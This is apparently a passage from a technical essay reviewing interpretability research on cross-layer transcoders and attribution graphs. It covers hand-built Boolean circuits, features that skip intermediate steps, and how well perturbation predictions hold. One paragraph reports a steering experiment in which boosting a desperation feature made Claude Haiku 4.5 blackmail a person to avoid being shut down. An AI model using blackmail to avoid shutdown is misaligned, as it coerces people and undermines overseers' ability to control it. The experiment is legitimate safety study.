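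The difference appeared in the features' connections to later features. Goel and colleagues ranked these with a measure called TWERA, which weights the connection between two features by how often they are active together, because a strong connection between features that are never active together has no effect in practice. The ineffective feature was connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes, while the effective one was connected to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green".

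If the first feature concerns green as a colour code, it should affect the answer when a prompt asks for that code. In a further test with the prompt "What is the hex value of green?", inhibiting the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

To see whether the pattern generalises, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the output on a given prompt when they multiplied it by a negative factor. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, placing the right answer at each position in the list twice to cancel out effects of order. The score is

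$$\frac{\text{rank of the right feature}-1}{\text{number of candidates}-1},$$

so 0 is perfect and random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts on which it is most active | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing, partly because the groups were deliberately made up of features with similar descriptions. Downstream connections helped modestly. In a group of five, a score of 0.457 corresponds to an average rank of 2.8, and 0.355 to 2.4. With only ten groups and no error bars, the size of the improvement is uncertain, and Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

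They also tried the idea on a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Haiku normally recognises the test and refuses. Of several features related to desperation, only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Increasing that feature made Haiku blackmail the person, while increasing the others did not.

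They don't report which layers these edits covered. If an edit covered too few of the layers a feature writes to, the feature could look ineffective for a reason unrelated to its connections.

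## Features that skip an intermediate step, in a Boolean circuit and a software licence

Editing a feature at every layer it writes to can still give misleading results, because the feature may merge two steps of the computation. In a multi-step circuit, one layer produces an intermediate feature and a later layer turns it into a different one. A single early CLT feature can have decoder vectors for both outputs, and the attribution graph then contains no intermediate step. Lange and colleagues showed this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), using a network whose steps they had built by hand. They then looked for signs of it in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

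### A network with known steps

The hand-built network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, so there are 16 possible inputs. The network has two MLP layers with residual connections and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

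Layer 1 has one:

$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

The neuron e is 1 when a is 1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise. The neuron f is 1 only when a is −1 and b is 1. So e + f is 1 when a XOR b is true and 0 otherwise, and g + h does the same for c and d. The sum e + f + g + h is 2 only when both XORs are true, which makes i equal to 1 for four of the 16 inputs. Each of the nine values has its own dimension in the residual stream.

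Lange and colleagues trained CLTs with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs, with various sparsity penalties. With a strong enough penalty, the CLT reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in layer 0. Four of them correspond to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and they write the intermediate values at layer 0 and the final answer at layer 1. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding intermediate values.

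This amounts to a lookup table, which needs only one layer of features. The sum a − b + c − d is 4 when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, and at most 2 for every other input. A feature with a threshold between 2 and 4 therefore picks out that input directly.

The PLT also reconstructed everything perfectly, but its layer-0 features can't write to layer 1, so it had to activate features there. Its layer-1 encoder had nonzero weights only for e, f, g and h, and those features were active only when both XORs were true, which matches the network's real second step.

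One reader of the work suggested testing inputs other than +1 and −1, since a false account of the mechanism should fail on some of them. An idealised version of the lookup table does fail when a = b = 1, c = 2 and d = −1. In the original network g is then 2, so i is 1. The lookup feature ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) and its three counterparts all give 0, while a feature that reads e + f + g + h still gives the right answer. Lange replied that faithfulness is a stricter requirement than agreement on new inputs, because two circuits can give the same output for every input and still work differently, as two methods of multiplication do.

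### Why training favours the shortcut

Nothing in the CLT's training objective depends on whether the steps are right. It consists of the reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, which Ameisen and colleagues define for each feature and token as

$$\lambda\tanh\!\big(c\,\|d_s\|\,a_s\big),\qquad \|d_s\|=\sqrt{\sum_{m\ge\ell_s}\|d_s^{m}\|^2},$$

where $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The norm is that of all the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. If a feature has $N$ decoder vectors of length 1, this norm is $\sqrt N$. If $N$ separate features each write one such vector, their norms add up to $N$. For sixteen layers, that is 4 against 16, and the sixteenth decoder vector adds only about 0.13 to the norm. The tanh levels off at 1, so for a strongly active feature the extra vectors cost even less.

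In the Boolean network, consider an input that makes both XORs true. A lookup feature writes two intermediate values at layer 0 and one final value at layer 1, for a norm of $\sqrt3\approx1.7$. An account with both steps needs at least one active feature at each layer, and their norms add up to at least $\sqrt2+1\approx2.4$. (These figures ignore the rescaling of the outputs that Lange and colleagues applied before training.)

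With a TopK activation, which keeps a fixed number of features active and sets the rest to zero, there is no penalty for extra decoder vectors. The variant in *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) somewhat favours features that have them. It ranks each feature by its activation times the norm of its joined decoder vectors, and keeps the highest. If two features write equally strongly at each layer they write to, the one that writes to more layers ranks higher.

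A shallow replacement for a deep computation usually needs many more features. In the Boolean network, four lookup features replace one layer-1 neuron. The penalty doesn't discourage this because it applies only to active features, and four features that are each active on one input incur no more penalty than one feature that is active on all four. The size of the CLT does limit the shortcut. If the network took the AND of ten XORs instead of two, a full lookup table would need 1,024 features for the true cases, and with twenty XORs it would need about a million.

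Lange and colleagues accept that such tables may be infeasible when there are many more possible inputs, so the Boolean result does not show how often CLTs skip steps in language models. However, a CLT can reduce its loss with a partial table that covers the combinations that are common in text, leaving the rest to ordinary features or to error.

Arithmetic may be an example. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) report that attribution graphs for addition contain lookup-table features for particular combinations of inputs. Other research suggests that transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometric operations, which the graphs do not seem to recover. Their remark applies to transcoders generally, not specifically to features that write to many layers.

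CLTs preserve some intermediate steps, such as the "Texas" features in the Haiku graph for the Dallas prompt. That graph also has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin". The edge may reflect a real shortcut in Haiku, but it would also appear if the CLT partly skipped the "Texas" step.

### Where the active features are

If early features take over later computation, a CLT should have more active features in early layers and fewer in late ones. Lange and colleagues tested this by training CLTs and PLTs for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active features per layer. They trained the PLTs for all layers jointly with a summed loss, so any unevenness caused by GPT-2's own activations would show up in both. The number of active PLT features was similar across layers, but in the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features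 as later layers.

For Gemma 2 2B, they compared attribution graphs from an open CLT with graphs from the Gemma Scope PLTs. They used 60 prompts (the caption to their plot gives 45), split equally among memorised texts, prompts written for the purpose and sentences from the internet. For each layer, they computed the share of positive contributions to the top logit that came from features up to that layer. With the PLTs, this share grew roughly linearly across layers. With the CLT, nearly all of the positive contribution came from layers 0 and 1. This comparison is less controlled than the one for GPT-2, because different groups trained the two sets of transcoders.

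Both results are consistent with CLTs skipping steps, but also with the legitimate merging that CLTs were designed for. The CLT for 18L replaced a chain of Copenhagen features with features at layer 1, which moved activity to an early layer but did not necessarily lose an intermediate concept. Counting active features can't distinguish the two cases. Lange and colleagues call this evidence indirect.

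The concentration in layer 0 is also not universal. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, with 360 active features per token that training could distribute freely across the layers. Counting layers from 1, most of layers 10 to 22 had 12 to 14 active features, with a peak of 14.4 at layer 16, and layer 36 had 0.9. A JumpReLU version also peaked at layer 16. Across layers 5 to 27, the number of active features correlated with how hard each layer was to reconstruct (a correlation of 0.85).

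The early layers were an exception. Layer 3 had 13.8 active features although it is easy to reconstruct, and Zhuo and colleagues connect this to the low penalty for writing to later layers that Lange and colleagues described. The last layers had few active features for the same reason, since earlier features partly reconstruct their outputs. So the incentive seems to operate in Qwen too, but it doesn't pull most of the activity into the first layer. Neither CLT used Ameisen and colleagues' penalty on decoder norms. The JumpReLU version penalised the number of active features, so extra decoder vectors added nothing to the penalty. If that were enough to cause a collapse into the first layer, it should have happened there.

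An individual graph can also depend mainly on late features. In Goodfire's CLT graph for the 1711 prompt, which is also for GPT-2 small, the active features are densest in the later layers near the final token. The features that promote larger numbers are often in later layers too, and have the strongest edges to the logits.

### The word "sell" in the MIT licence

Lange and colleagues' most detailed example from a real model is a passage of the MIT licence, a standard permission notice for software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". The researchers wanted to know whether the model relies only on memorised text from the licence or also on what it has learned about grammar in general.

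In the PLT graph, two groups of late features at the token "or" combine to give "sell" a probability of nearly 100%. One group promotes every form of the word, including "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "build", "install" and "bake". The verb features connect to the earlier verbs in the list and to features for software and legal text. On this account, Gemma uses its ordinary grammar and adds a small correction for the memorised word.

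The verb features are also active in text other than the licence. Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active where expected in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. When they steered the features at −0.7 times their activation, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same edit on an invented licence moved the predictions towards words like "publishing", "printing" and "licensing".

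They found no counterpart to the verb features in the CLT graph. The graph does contain a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and another that is active at exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Those features connect mainly to features at layers 0 and 1, which either identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. The CLT graph therefore suggests that Gemma looks up a memorised text and makes little use of grammar.

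If the PLT graph is right, changing how Gemma handles verb forms should also affect how it completes the licence, whereas if the CLT graph is right, the change should have little effect on the memorised word. The steering result does not confirm the PLT graph's prediction. The verb features write a direction that promotes present-tense verbs, so subtracting it should lower "sell" relative to "selling" however Gemma arrived at the word. The 11 prompts out of 20 are better evidence that the features represent something general, but they don't show that Gemma's own MLPs use it the way the PLT does.

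Nobody knows the real steps in Gemma, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right here and the intermediate structure could be an artifact of the PLT. Even a transcoder for one layer can learn the wrong mechanism. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles, illustrates this with a transcoder trained on a layer where two neurons compute the absolute value function exactly, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

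Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that PLT features that match a single neuron deserve more trust. They trained transcoders more than once and checked which features reappeared. In the smallest transcoder, which had about 32,000 features, about 7,600 of the 8,100 features that matched a single neuron also had a close match in another training run. Only about 2,200 of the remaining features did, or roughly one in eleven. It would therefore help to know whether the verb features match individual neurons in Gemma, because if they do, they are unlikely to be an accident of training.

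Another reader objected that the CLT might have missed a middle-layer feature in this one case. A limited number of features could cause that without any bias towards early layers. Lange answered that the sparsity loss encourages such misses, so this was not a one-off error, and that more case studies were under way.

### Breaking the handoff between layers

An edit can seem to confirm the false one-step account of the Boolean network. When a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the values of e, g and i are all 1. On this input, an idealised CLT has one active feature, with decoder values of 1 for e and g at layer 0 and 1 for i at layer 1. If an experimenter removes this feature by constrained patching over both layers, the edit sets e and g to 0 and clamps layer 1's output to 1 − 1 = 0. The one-step account predicts that i will become 0, but the clamp would set i to 0 however layer 1 had computed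 it.

To see this, compare the original with a second network in which layer 1 ignores e, f, g and h. It has four neurons that read the inputs directly, such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), and they all write to i. Its layers work side by side, so for this network the one-step account is correct. Both networks have the same MLP inputs and outputs on all 16 inputs. Here is what the final stream contains after each edit:

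| Procedure | Two-step network: e, g, i | Side-by-side network: e, g, i |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Constrained patching over both layers | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Additive all-layer injection | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Source-only injection | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Broken handoff | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

Constrained patching gives the same result in both columns. Additive injection double-counts in the two-step network, which leaves i at −1. Source-only injection gives different results for the two networks, but it also removes e and g from the final stream. In a language model, that removal alone could change the output, and the experimenter couldn't tell from the output which of the two changes mattered.

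In the last row, layer 0's output stays in the stream, but layer 1 cannot read it. Lange and colleagues recommend this test for distinguishing a multi-step circuit from layers that work in parallel. If the layers are independent, blocking the read leaves the behaviour intact. They could run the test easily in the Boolean network, where every value has its own dimension, and blocking the read broke the computation. Removing the layer-1 neuron would not have distinguished the two cases, because that neuron writes i whether it reads the intermediate values or the original inputs.

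The comparison also shows that the PLT's success depended on the network. A PLT trained on the second network would have the same training data, so it would probably again learn a layer-1 feature that reads e, f, g and h, which would be wrong for that network. Neither kind of transcoder can distinguish the two networks using these 16 inputs, so an intervention is needed to tell which network is present.

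In a language model, an experimenter could break a handoff with two runs:

1. Remove the feature's output at its source layer only, and record what a chosen later MLP writes.
2. Run the unedited model again, but overwrite that MLP's output with the recorded one.

If the output changes, the later MLP depends on what the feature wrote at its source layer, but the MLP could still be amplifying what was written there. Lange and colleagues regard an earlier-layer write in a direction largely orthogonal to the later layer's output as unambiguous evidence of a multi-step circuit. That claim seems too strong for a real model, given how much the directions of crosscoder features drift between layers.

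Hiding only part of the signal also suggests that layer 1 of the Boolean network computes an AND, which needs both values. If the layer can't read e but still reads g, i falls from 1 to 0, whereas an amplifier that responds in proportion would lose only half its output.

A negative result would be harder to interpret in a language model than in the Boolean network, because the reconstruction error may carry some of the same information to the later MLP. If that MLP hardly responds, either the layers work in parallel or the first run removed too little of the information. Lange and colleagues report the test only for the Boolean network, so the question about the licence remains open.

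They also found steering with CLT features often less straightforward than they had expected, given that a CLT represents each feature only once. Skipped steps could cause this, but so could editing at the wrong layers.

### Changing how CLTs are trained

Lange and colleagues considered the most promising remedy to be changing the penalty so that it uses the sum of the norms of a feature's decoder vectors instead of the norm of the joined vector. Sixteen equal vectors would then count 16 times as much as one, rather than 4 times. They had not trained a CLT this way, but a commenter who tried it on Qwen 3 models saw little difference in the spread of active features across layers. The range of decoder norms grew, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set. This is weak evidence because the comment gives no figures.

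The tanh itself may explain the result. Let $x$ be the value of $c\,\|d\|\,a$ for one decoder vector, and suppose sixteen layers need equal writes. The penalties, leaving out $\lambda$, are:

| $x$ | One feature, joined norm | One feature, summed norms | Sixteen separate features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.4 |

If the sum is inside the tanh, no feature's penalty can exceed 1, however many layers it writes to. The change nearly equalises the penalties when the writes are weak but makes almost no difference when they are strong. Applying the tanh to each decoder vector separately and then adding the results would give the single feature the same penalty as the sixteen, but it would also penalise features that several layers really do build together.

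A second proposal is to penalise uneven numbers of active features across layers. This could force the CLT to learn spurious features for a layer that does very little. Zhuo and colleagues found that a CLT with exactly ten active features in every layer performed worse than one trained to distribute the same total freely. Its average reconstruction error was 27.6% rather than 27.1%, and its replacement score was 0.58 rather than 0.62. They did not test whether the even distribution preserved more intermediate steps.

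The most direct proposal limits how many layers a feature may write to, for example to a window of five. In a model with 80 layers, a five-layer window would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. It would also make edits easier to interpret, because amplifying a feature by additive injection overshoots less when the feature writes to fewer layers.

The drawback of the limit is that a long amplification chain would again need several features, at least four to cover 17 layers with windows of five. The limit also would not prevent every skipped step, since a feature could still merge two steps inside its window. In the Boolean network the steps are in adjacent layers, so only a one-layer window would rule out the shortcut, and a CLT with that window is a PLT. Lange and colleagues expect the limit to help mainly with long jumps, which they believe account for many of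 the problematic cases.

A search of the 2026 literature found no test of limiting how far a feature writes. Draye and colleagues describe several training options in CLT-Forge, but not this one. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tried CLTs with tied decoder weights on GPT-2 and found that they did not outperform ordinary CLTs. Tying the weights reduces the number of parameters but does not limit how far a feature writes.

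Lange and colleagues also suggest rewarding features whose activations correlate with those of real neurons at each layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested a related idea on single-layer transcoders by adding a training term that pulls each feature's encoder and decoder towards a combination of four neurons. The resulting transcoder matched the MLP's Jacobian better than the baseline, but its share of unexplained variance was 0.018 higher and its effect on the model's predictions was somewhat worse. Nobody appears to have tried this on a CLT.

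The usual scores would not reliably show whether any of these remedies works. The CLT for the Boolean network reconstructs everything, so its graph has no error nodes and its replacement score is perfect, even though the CLT leaves out the second step. A useful comparison would be to train CLTs with and without the remedy and check how many of their one-step connections still hold when the handoff is broken.

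## How far predicted effects hold in an 18-layer model

Good reconstruction can hide a skipped step, so a more direct check on a CLT is to disturb the network and compare the effects with the CLT's predictions. Ameisen and colleagues ran three such tests. Two compare numbers from attribution graphs with the effects of removing features. The third and most demanding applies the same disturbance to 18L and to the local replacement model, and compares the two at every later layer.

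### Predicting which features matter to the output

An attribution graph's estimate of how much a feature matters is its influence on the output. It uses the same matrix of shares $A$ as the measure of path length, but adds up paths of every length:

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I.$$

Suppose a feature directly supplies 10% of a logit's input and 50% of the input to a second feature, which supplies 40% of the logit's input. The first feature's total influence on the logit is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, of which the direct edge contributes 0.1.

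On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature by constrained patching over various ranges of layers. They measured the effect as the KL divergence between the edited and unedited runs, which shows how far the next-token probabilities moved. They then correlated the logarithm of that divergence with the logarithms of three possible predictors: the feature's influence, its direct edge to the logit and its activation. Influence predicted the effects best, then the direct edge, then activation.

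Influence predicts effects better than the direct edge only if the indirect paths in the graph correspond to something in the network. Its better predictions are therefore some evidence for multi-step paths in general, beyond the acronym and Dallas examples, though they don't show that any particular path is right.

### Predicting which later features respond

To test effects between features, Ameisen and colleagues again ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, but always over the source layer and the two layers after it. For each later feature, they measured the change in activation relative to its original value, ignoring the sign. The Spearman correlation between this change and the influence in the graph averaged 0.72. In the scatter plots for three prompts, few pairs of features had a large influence and no effect, or the reverse.

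A Spearman correlation compares only rankings. If both quantities roughly follow a bell curve after some rescaling, a correlation of 0.72 means that the graph correctly predicts which of two effects is larger about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of this agreement is to be expected, because constrained patching nearly guarantees direct effects. If the source layer is 5, the edit covers layers 5 to 7 and includes every decoder vector behind a direct edge to layers 6 to 8. Ameisen and colleagues wanted to know whether initially inactive components would switch on and dampen the edit, but the MLPs at layers 5 to 7 can't do so while clamped. Only targets from layer 9 onwards read the output of an MLP that was free to respond. A separate correlation for those targets would be more informative than the pooled figure.

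Neither test is much of a check on the size of an effect, because both correlations would stay the same if every real effect were ten times as large as the graph implied. The tests also don't check sign, since influence uses absolute values. A feature that raises a logit by one path and lowers it equally by another has a large influence, although removing it might have no effect.

### The same disturbance in two models

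Ameisen and colleagues also compared the direction and size of the resulting changes by perturbing 18L and its local replacement model at a single token position, with attention patterns fixed in both. Features in the local model that were inactive on the prompt could become active in response, as in iterative patching.

They used three kinds of disturbance:

- adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream;
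- adding a random direction to the residual stream;
- changing the value of a feature in an earlier layer.

They consider the last the most realistic. The network may hardly respond to a random direction, while an encoder vector is by definition a direction to which the replacement model is especially sensitive.

At each later layer they subtracted the activations of the undisturbed run from those of the disturbed run, separately for each model. This gives two change vectors, $\delta_{\text{orig}}$ for 18L and $\delta_{\text{rep}}$ for the local replacement model. Their cosine similarity $c$ measures agreement in direction: 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. The normalized squared error also depends on size. If it is normalized in the usual way, by the size of the original's change, then

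$$\frac{\|\delta_{\text{rep}}-\delta_{\text{orig}}\|^2}{\|\delta_{\text{orig}}\|^2}=1+k^2-2kc,\qquad k=\frac{\|\delta_{\text{rep}}\|}{\|\delta_{\text{orig}}\|}.$$

A model that predicted no change at all would score 1.

One layer after the disturbance, the cosine was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. By the formula, these figures fit a change in the replacement model that points about 37 degrees off and is either the right size ($k=1$) or 0.6 times the right size. The cosine of 0.8 is towards the high end for the largest CLT at this distance, where values ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8 across layers and kinds of disturbance.

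Even this agreement is partly automatic if the comparison uses residual stream activations, because a vector that the experimenter adds to both streams is still there one layer later, whatever the MLPs do.

Agreement then gets worse with depth. Each layer of the local model responds a little differently from the real MLP, and the difference enters the residual stream, which all later features read. A feature near its threshold may switch on in one model while the corresponding signal stays off in the other. Ameisen and colleagues found that agreement on the direction of the changes deteriorated gradually, but described the effect on their size as potentially "catastrophically detrimental".

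By this formula, if the cosine is 0.8, a predicted change of the right size has an error of 0.4, but one three times too large has an error of 5.2. When $k$ exceeds $2c$, the replacement model's prediction is worse than predicting no change, even though the predicted direction may still be useful.

### Why fixed denominators could inflate the effects

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalization explains why the predicted size of an effect can be so wrong while its predicted direction remains correlated with the actual one. In 18L, a disturbance that lengthens the residual stream vector also raises the denominator by which each sublayer divides its input, so later layers receive a smaller version of the disturbance. The local model keeps the denominators from the undisturbed run and therefore doesn't shrink the disturbance in this way.

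In an example with invented numbers, the undisturbed stream has length 10, and the disturbance adds a component of length 5 at right angles to it. Every later layer reads this component and adds 20% of what it reads. The component grows by a factor of 1.2 per layer if the denominators are fixed. If they adjust, each layer reads the component multiplied by the ratio of the undisturbed stream's length to the disturbed stream's length.

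| Layers after the disturbance | Length, adjusting denominators | Length, fixed denominators | Normalized error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.7 | 12.4 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 31.0 | 0.43 |
| 15 | 27.8 | 77.0 | 3.1 |

The predicted direction is exactly right throughout because the example has only one direction. The predicted size becomes inaccurate because growth slows down in one case and stays exponential in the other.

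If the disturbance starts at length 0.5 instead of 5, the two lengths differ by less than 2% after ten layers. Fixed denominators therefore approximate small edits fairly well but large ones poorly, which is another reason to distrust the graph's predictions at steering factors such as −10. Ameisen and colleagues also note that their squared errors depend on the scale of the disturbance.

Their explanation remains a suspicion. One could test it by letting the local model recompute its denominators after the disturbance and checking whether it then predicts the sizes of the effects correctly. The model would no longer be linear between features, but it would still match 18L when undisturbed.

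### Larger dictionaries and PLTs

Larger CLTs reconstruct MLP outputs better, and their graphs have higher replacement scores, but they did no better on the disturbance test. The cosine was largely the same for all CLT sizes and slightly lower for the largest, and the errors in magnitude got worse as the number of features grew. Choosing a CLT by its reconstruction error could therefore mean choosing one that predicts the effects of edits less well.

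Ameisen and colleagues don't explain this, but feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones, may contribute. They collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for features that promote the word. One feature in the CLT with 300,000 features was active on six of the prompts, while almost half of the "during" features in the CLT with 30 million were active on only one. With many narrow features, a disturbance could switch on several near-duplicates that together write too much, but nobody appears to have tested this.

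PLTs gave broadly similar cosines. To compare squared errors fairly, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed a layer-5 feature and scaled the disturbance for each sample so that layer 6 always changed by the same proportion. The PLTs had lower error than the CLTs one layer after the disturbance. After several layers, error built up slightly faster in the largest PLTs than in the CLTs, perhaps because a CLT's connections across layers shorten the paths, leaving fewer steps where errors can arise.

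The way CLTs merge steps could explain the PLTs' early advantage. Suppose features at layers 1 to 4 account for part of the MLP output at layer 6. A disturbance at layer 5 comes too late to affect those features, so the CLT's reconstruction of that part stays the same. The real MLP at layer 6 reads the disturbed stream, so that part of its output may well change. A PLT reconstructs the layer-6 output entirely from features that read the stream at layer 6, so all of its reconstruction can respond to the disturbance. The Copenhagen features at layer 1 have the same limitation as the CLT features in this example.

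### Why supernode experiments succeed anyway

Ameisen and colleagues admit that the decay over several layers seems at odds with the success of their steering experiments, and they suspect a combination of factors explains this. In their limitations section, they conclude that the graphs predict effects reasonably well a few layers downstream but much worse many layers downstream, and that the circuit descriptions may be accurate only "at a very coarse level".

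The supernode experiments are a much less strict test than the comparison of change vectors. They mainly check the direction of an effect, and the choice of steering factor masks errors in its predicted size.

Editing a group of features can also average out errors. Suppose each feature's predicted effect has a cosine of 0.6 with its real effect. If a supernode has six features that push in the same direction and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel and the group's cosine is about 0.88. Grouping doesn't help if the features share the same error, for example because the CLT has skipped a step that they all feed.

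Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so even a low cosine such as 0.3 is far above chance. A prediction with that cosine to the real effect can therefore be good enough to tell which answer an edit favours, although it would describe the network's state poorly.

For these reasons, a result such as "Sacramento" replacing "Austin" is compatible with a graph that gets most individual effects wrong ten layers later.

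### Replacing more and more layers of a vision model

Newer work on images shows more clearly how errors accumulate when CLT features feed into later ones. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) trains CLTs on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each as a token. It also has one summary token, which supplies the final representation of the image.

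They replaced MLP outputs with CLT reconstructions over a range of layers that always ended at the last one. Each reconstruction affected the input to the next layer's features, as in the full replacement model, and no error terms corrected it. CLIP then had to choose the right label for each image. For the version with larger patches, which has 12 layers numbered 0 to 11, accuracy on a set of 100 ImageNet classes was:

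| Layers replaced, at all tokens | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 10–11 | 80.6% | 80.7% |
| 7–11 | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| 3–11 | 75.4% | 76.5% |
| 0–11 | 68.9% | 70.1% |

Replacing the last five layers had almost no effect, but replacing all twelve lowered accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell slightly more with the CLT than with the PLTs. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced all twelve layers at the summary token only, accuracy stayed at 80.9%. They suggest that the CLT's reconstruction of this token draws on many source layers, so an error in one of them matters less. A simpler explanation is that the summary token keeps receiving information from patches that still use the original MLPs.

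Small differences in reconstruction led to large differences in accuracy once all layers were involved. On the version of CLIP with smaller patches, a JumpReLU CLT explained 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs and lost 1.2 points of accuracy, while a CLT with a different activation rule explained 91% and lost 13.6 points.

These accuracies come from ordinary images with no feature edited, so they measure how reconstruction errors build up rather than mechanistic faithfulness. The effects of an edit should be harder to predict, because editing takes the network away from the inputs the CLT was trained on.

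Chatzoudis and colleagues also claim that the CLT attributes the final layer's output to the right source layers. When they removed the highest-scoring source layer's contribution to the reconstruction for each image, accuracy on the ImageNet classes fell from 80.5% to 74.9%. Keeping only the top four contributions preserved accuracy. The two edits had much more similar effects on the other two datasets. Because they edited the CLT's own sum at the last layer, the result shows which terms of the reconstruction carry the information, but not that the real final MLP depends on those earlier layers.

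### One CLT on a model with edited weights

Changing the network's weights tests a CLT differently, because the MLPs no longer compute exactly what the CLT learned. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) used MEMIT, a method for rewriting single facts, to change the MLP weights in layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B. In their main example, the edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then built attribution graphs for the original and edited models with the same CLT, which has 426,000 features.

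Across 20 such edits, the replacement score on prompts about the changed fact fell by a median of about 0.3. The completeness score, which gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to important nodes comes from features instead of errors, fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about neighbouring facts. With ten facts edited in one model, the replacement score fell further, from 0.47 to 0.36, and it stayed near 0.35 with up to a thousand facts edited.

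Much of the drop was inevitable because MEMIT doesn't change layers 0 to 2. The MLP at layer 3 therefore gets the same input in both models, and the CLT's reconstruction of its output is also the same, so any change the edit makes to that output must go into the error node. The drop shows that the CLT can't represent the new computation, but it isn't evidence that the CLT misdescribed the original model.

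The case does show how an average can hide a local failure. To adapt the CLT to the edited model, Friedman and Song trained it further on Wikipedia text processed by that model, planning to stop once the CLT was as good on general text as it had been for the original model. In all 20 trials it met that standard at the first check, after 100 steps, but the replacement score on the edited fact hardly recovered.

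Friedman and Song also patched features in the unedited model to test whether those that changed between the two graphs affect the answer. To bring out the new answer, they activated the top 5% of features that had appeared after the edit, ranked by how much their influence had changed. This raised the new answer's logit, relative to the average logit, by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by influence alone. The two selections suppressed the old answer about equally well (−42.4 and −41.3). When they kept only features that had changed more than on neighbouring facts, choosing by influence alone worked better (−35.3 against −24.8).

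These figures cover 24 edits and take the best results over several strengths and ranges, so they overstate what a typical patch would do. They still agree with Ameisen and colleagues' first test on a different model, where influence was a good guide to which features matter for an answer the model already gives. It was less useful for finding features that bring out an answer the model doesn't give.

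## What frozen attention hides, in induction and multiple-choice prompts

Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed both when they build a graph and when they test it with edits. So neither the graph nor the test can show that a feature matters because it changes which tokens a head attends to, even though on some prompts this change is the most important step in the computation.

### The part of a head's output that freezing keeps

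At one token, a head outputs a weighted sum $\sum_j A_jV_j$. Here $A_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$, and $V_j$ is the value, meaning what the head copies from that token. An edit can change both, and the output then changes by

$$\sum_j\big(A_j\,\Delta V_j+\Delta A_j\,V_j+\Delta A_j\,\Delta V_j\big).$$

Freezing attention sets every $\Delta A_j$ to zero, leaving only the first term, the effect of copying different content from the same positions.

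A softmax turns attention scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Suppose a head gives two earlier tokens scores of 2 and 0 (the numbers for this head are invented, here and in later examples). The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, and if the tokens have values of 1 and 0, the head outputs 0.88. If we remove a feature at the current token that supplied the whole score of 2, both weights become 0.5 and the output falls to 0.50. With frozen attention, the weights don't change, so the output stays at 0.88 and the feature appears to have no effect.

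If the edit also lowers the first token's value from 1 to 0.6, the three terms are −0.35, −0.38 and +0.15. The output falls by 0.58, but by only 0.35 in the frozen run.

Frozen attention hides the effect of small edits too. Lowering the score from 2 to 1.9 lowers the output by about 0.011, but the frozen run shows no change. By contrast, fixing the normalization denominators in the earlier example caused little error when edits were small.

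### The second "Aunt"

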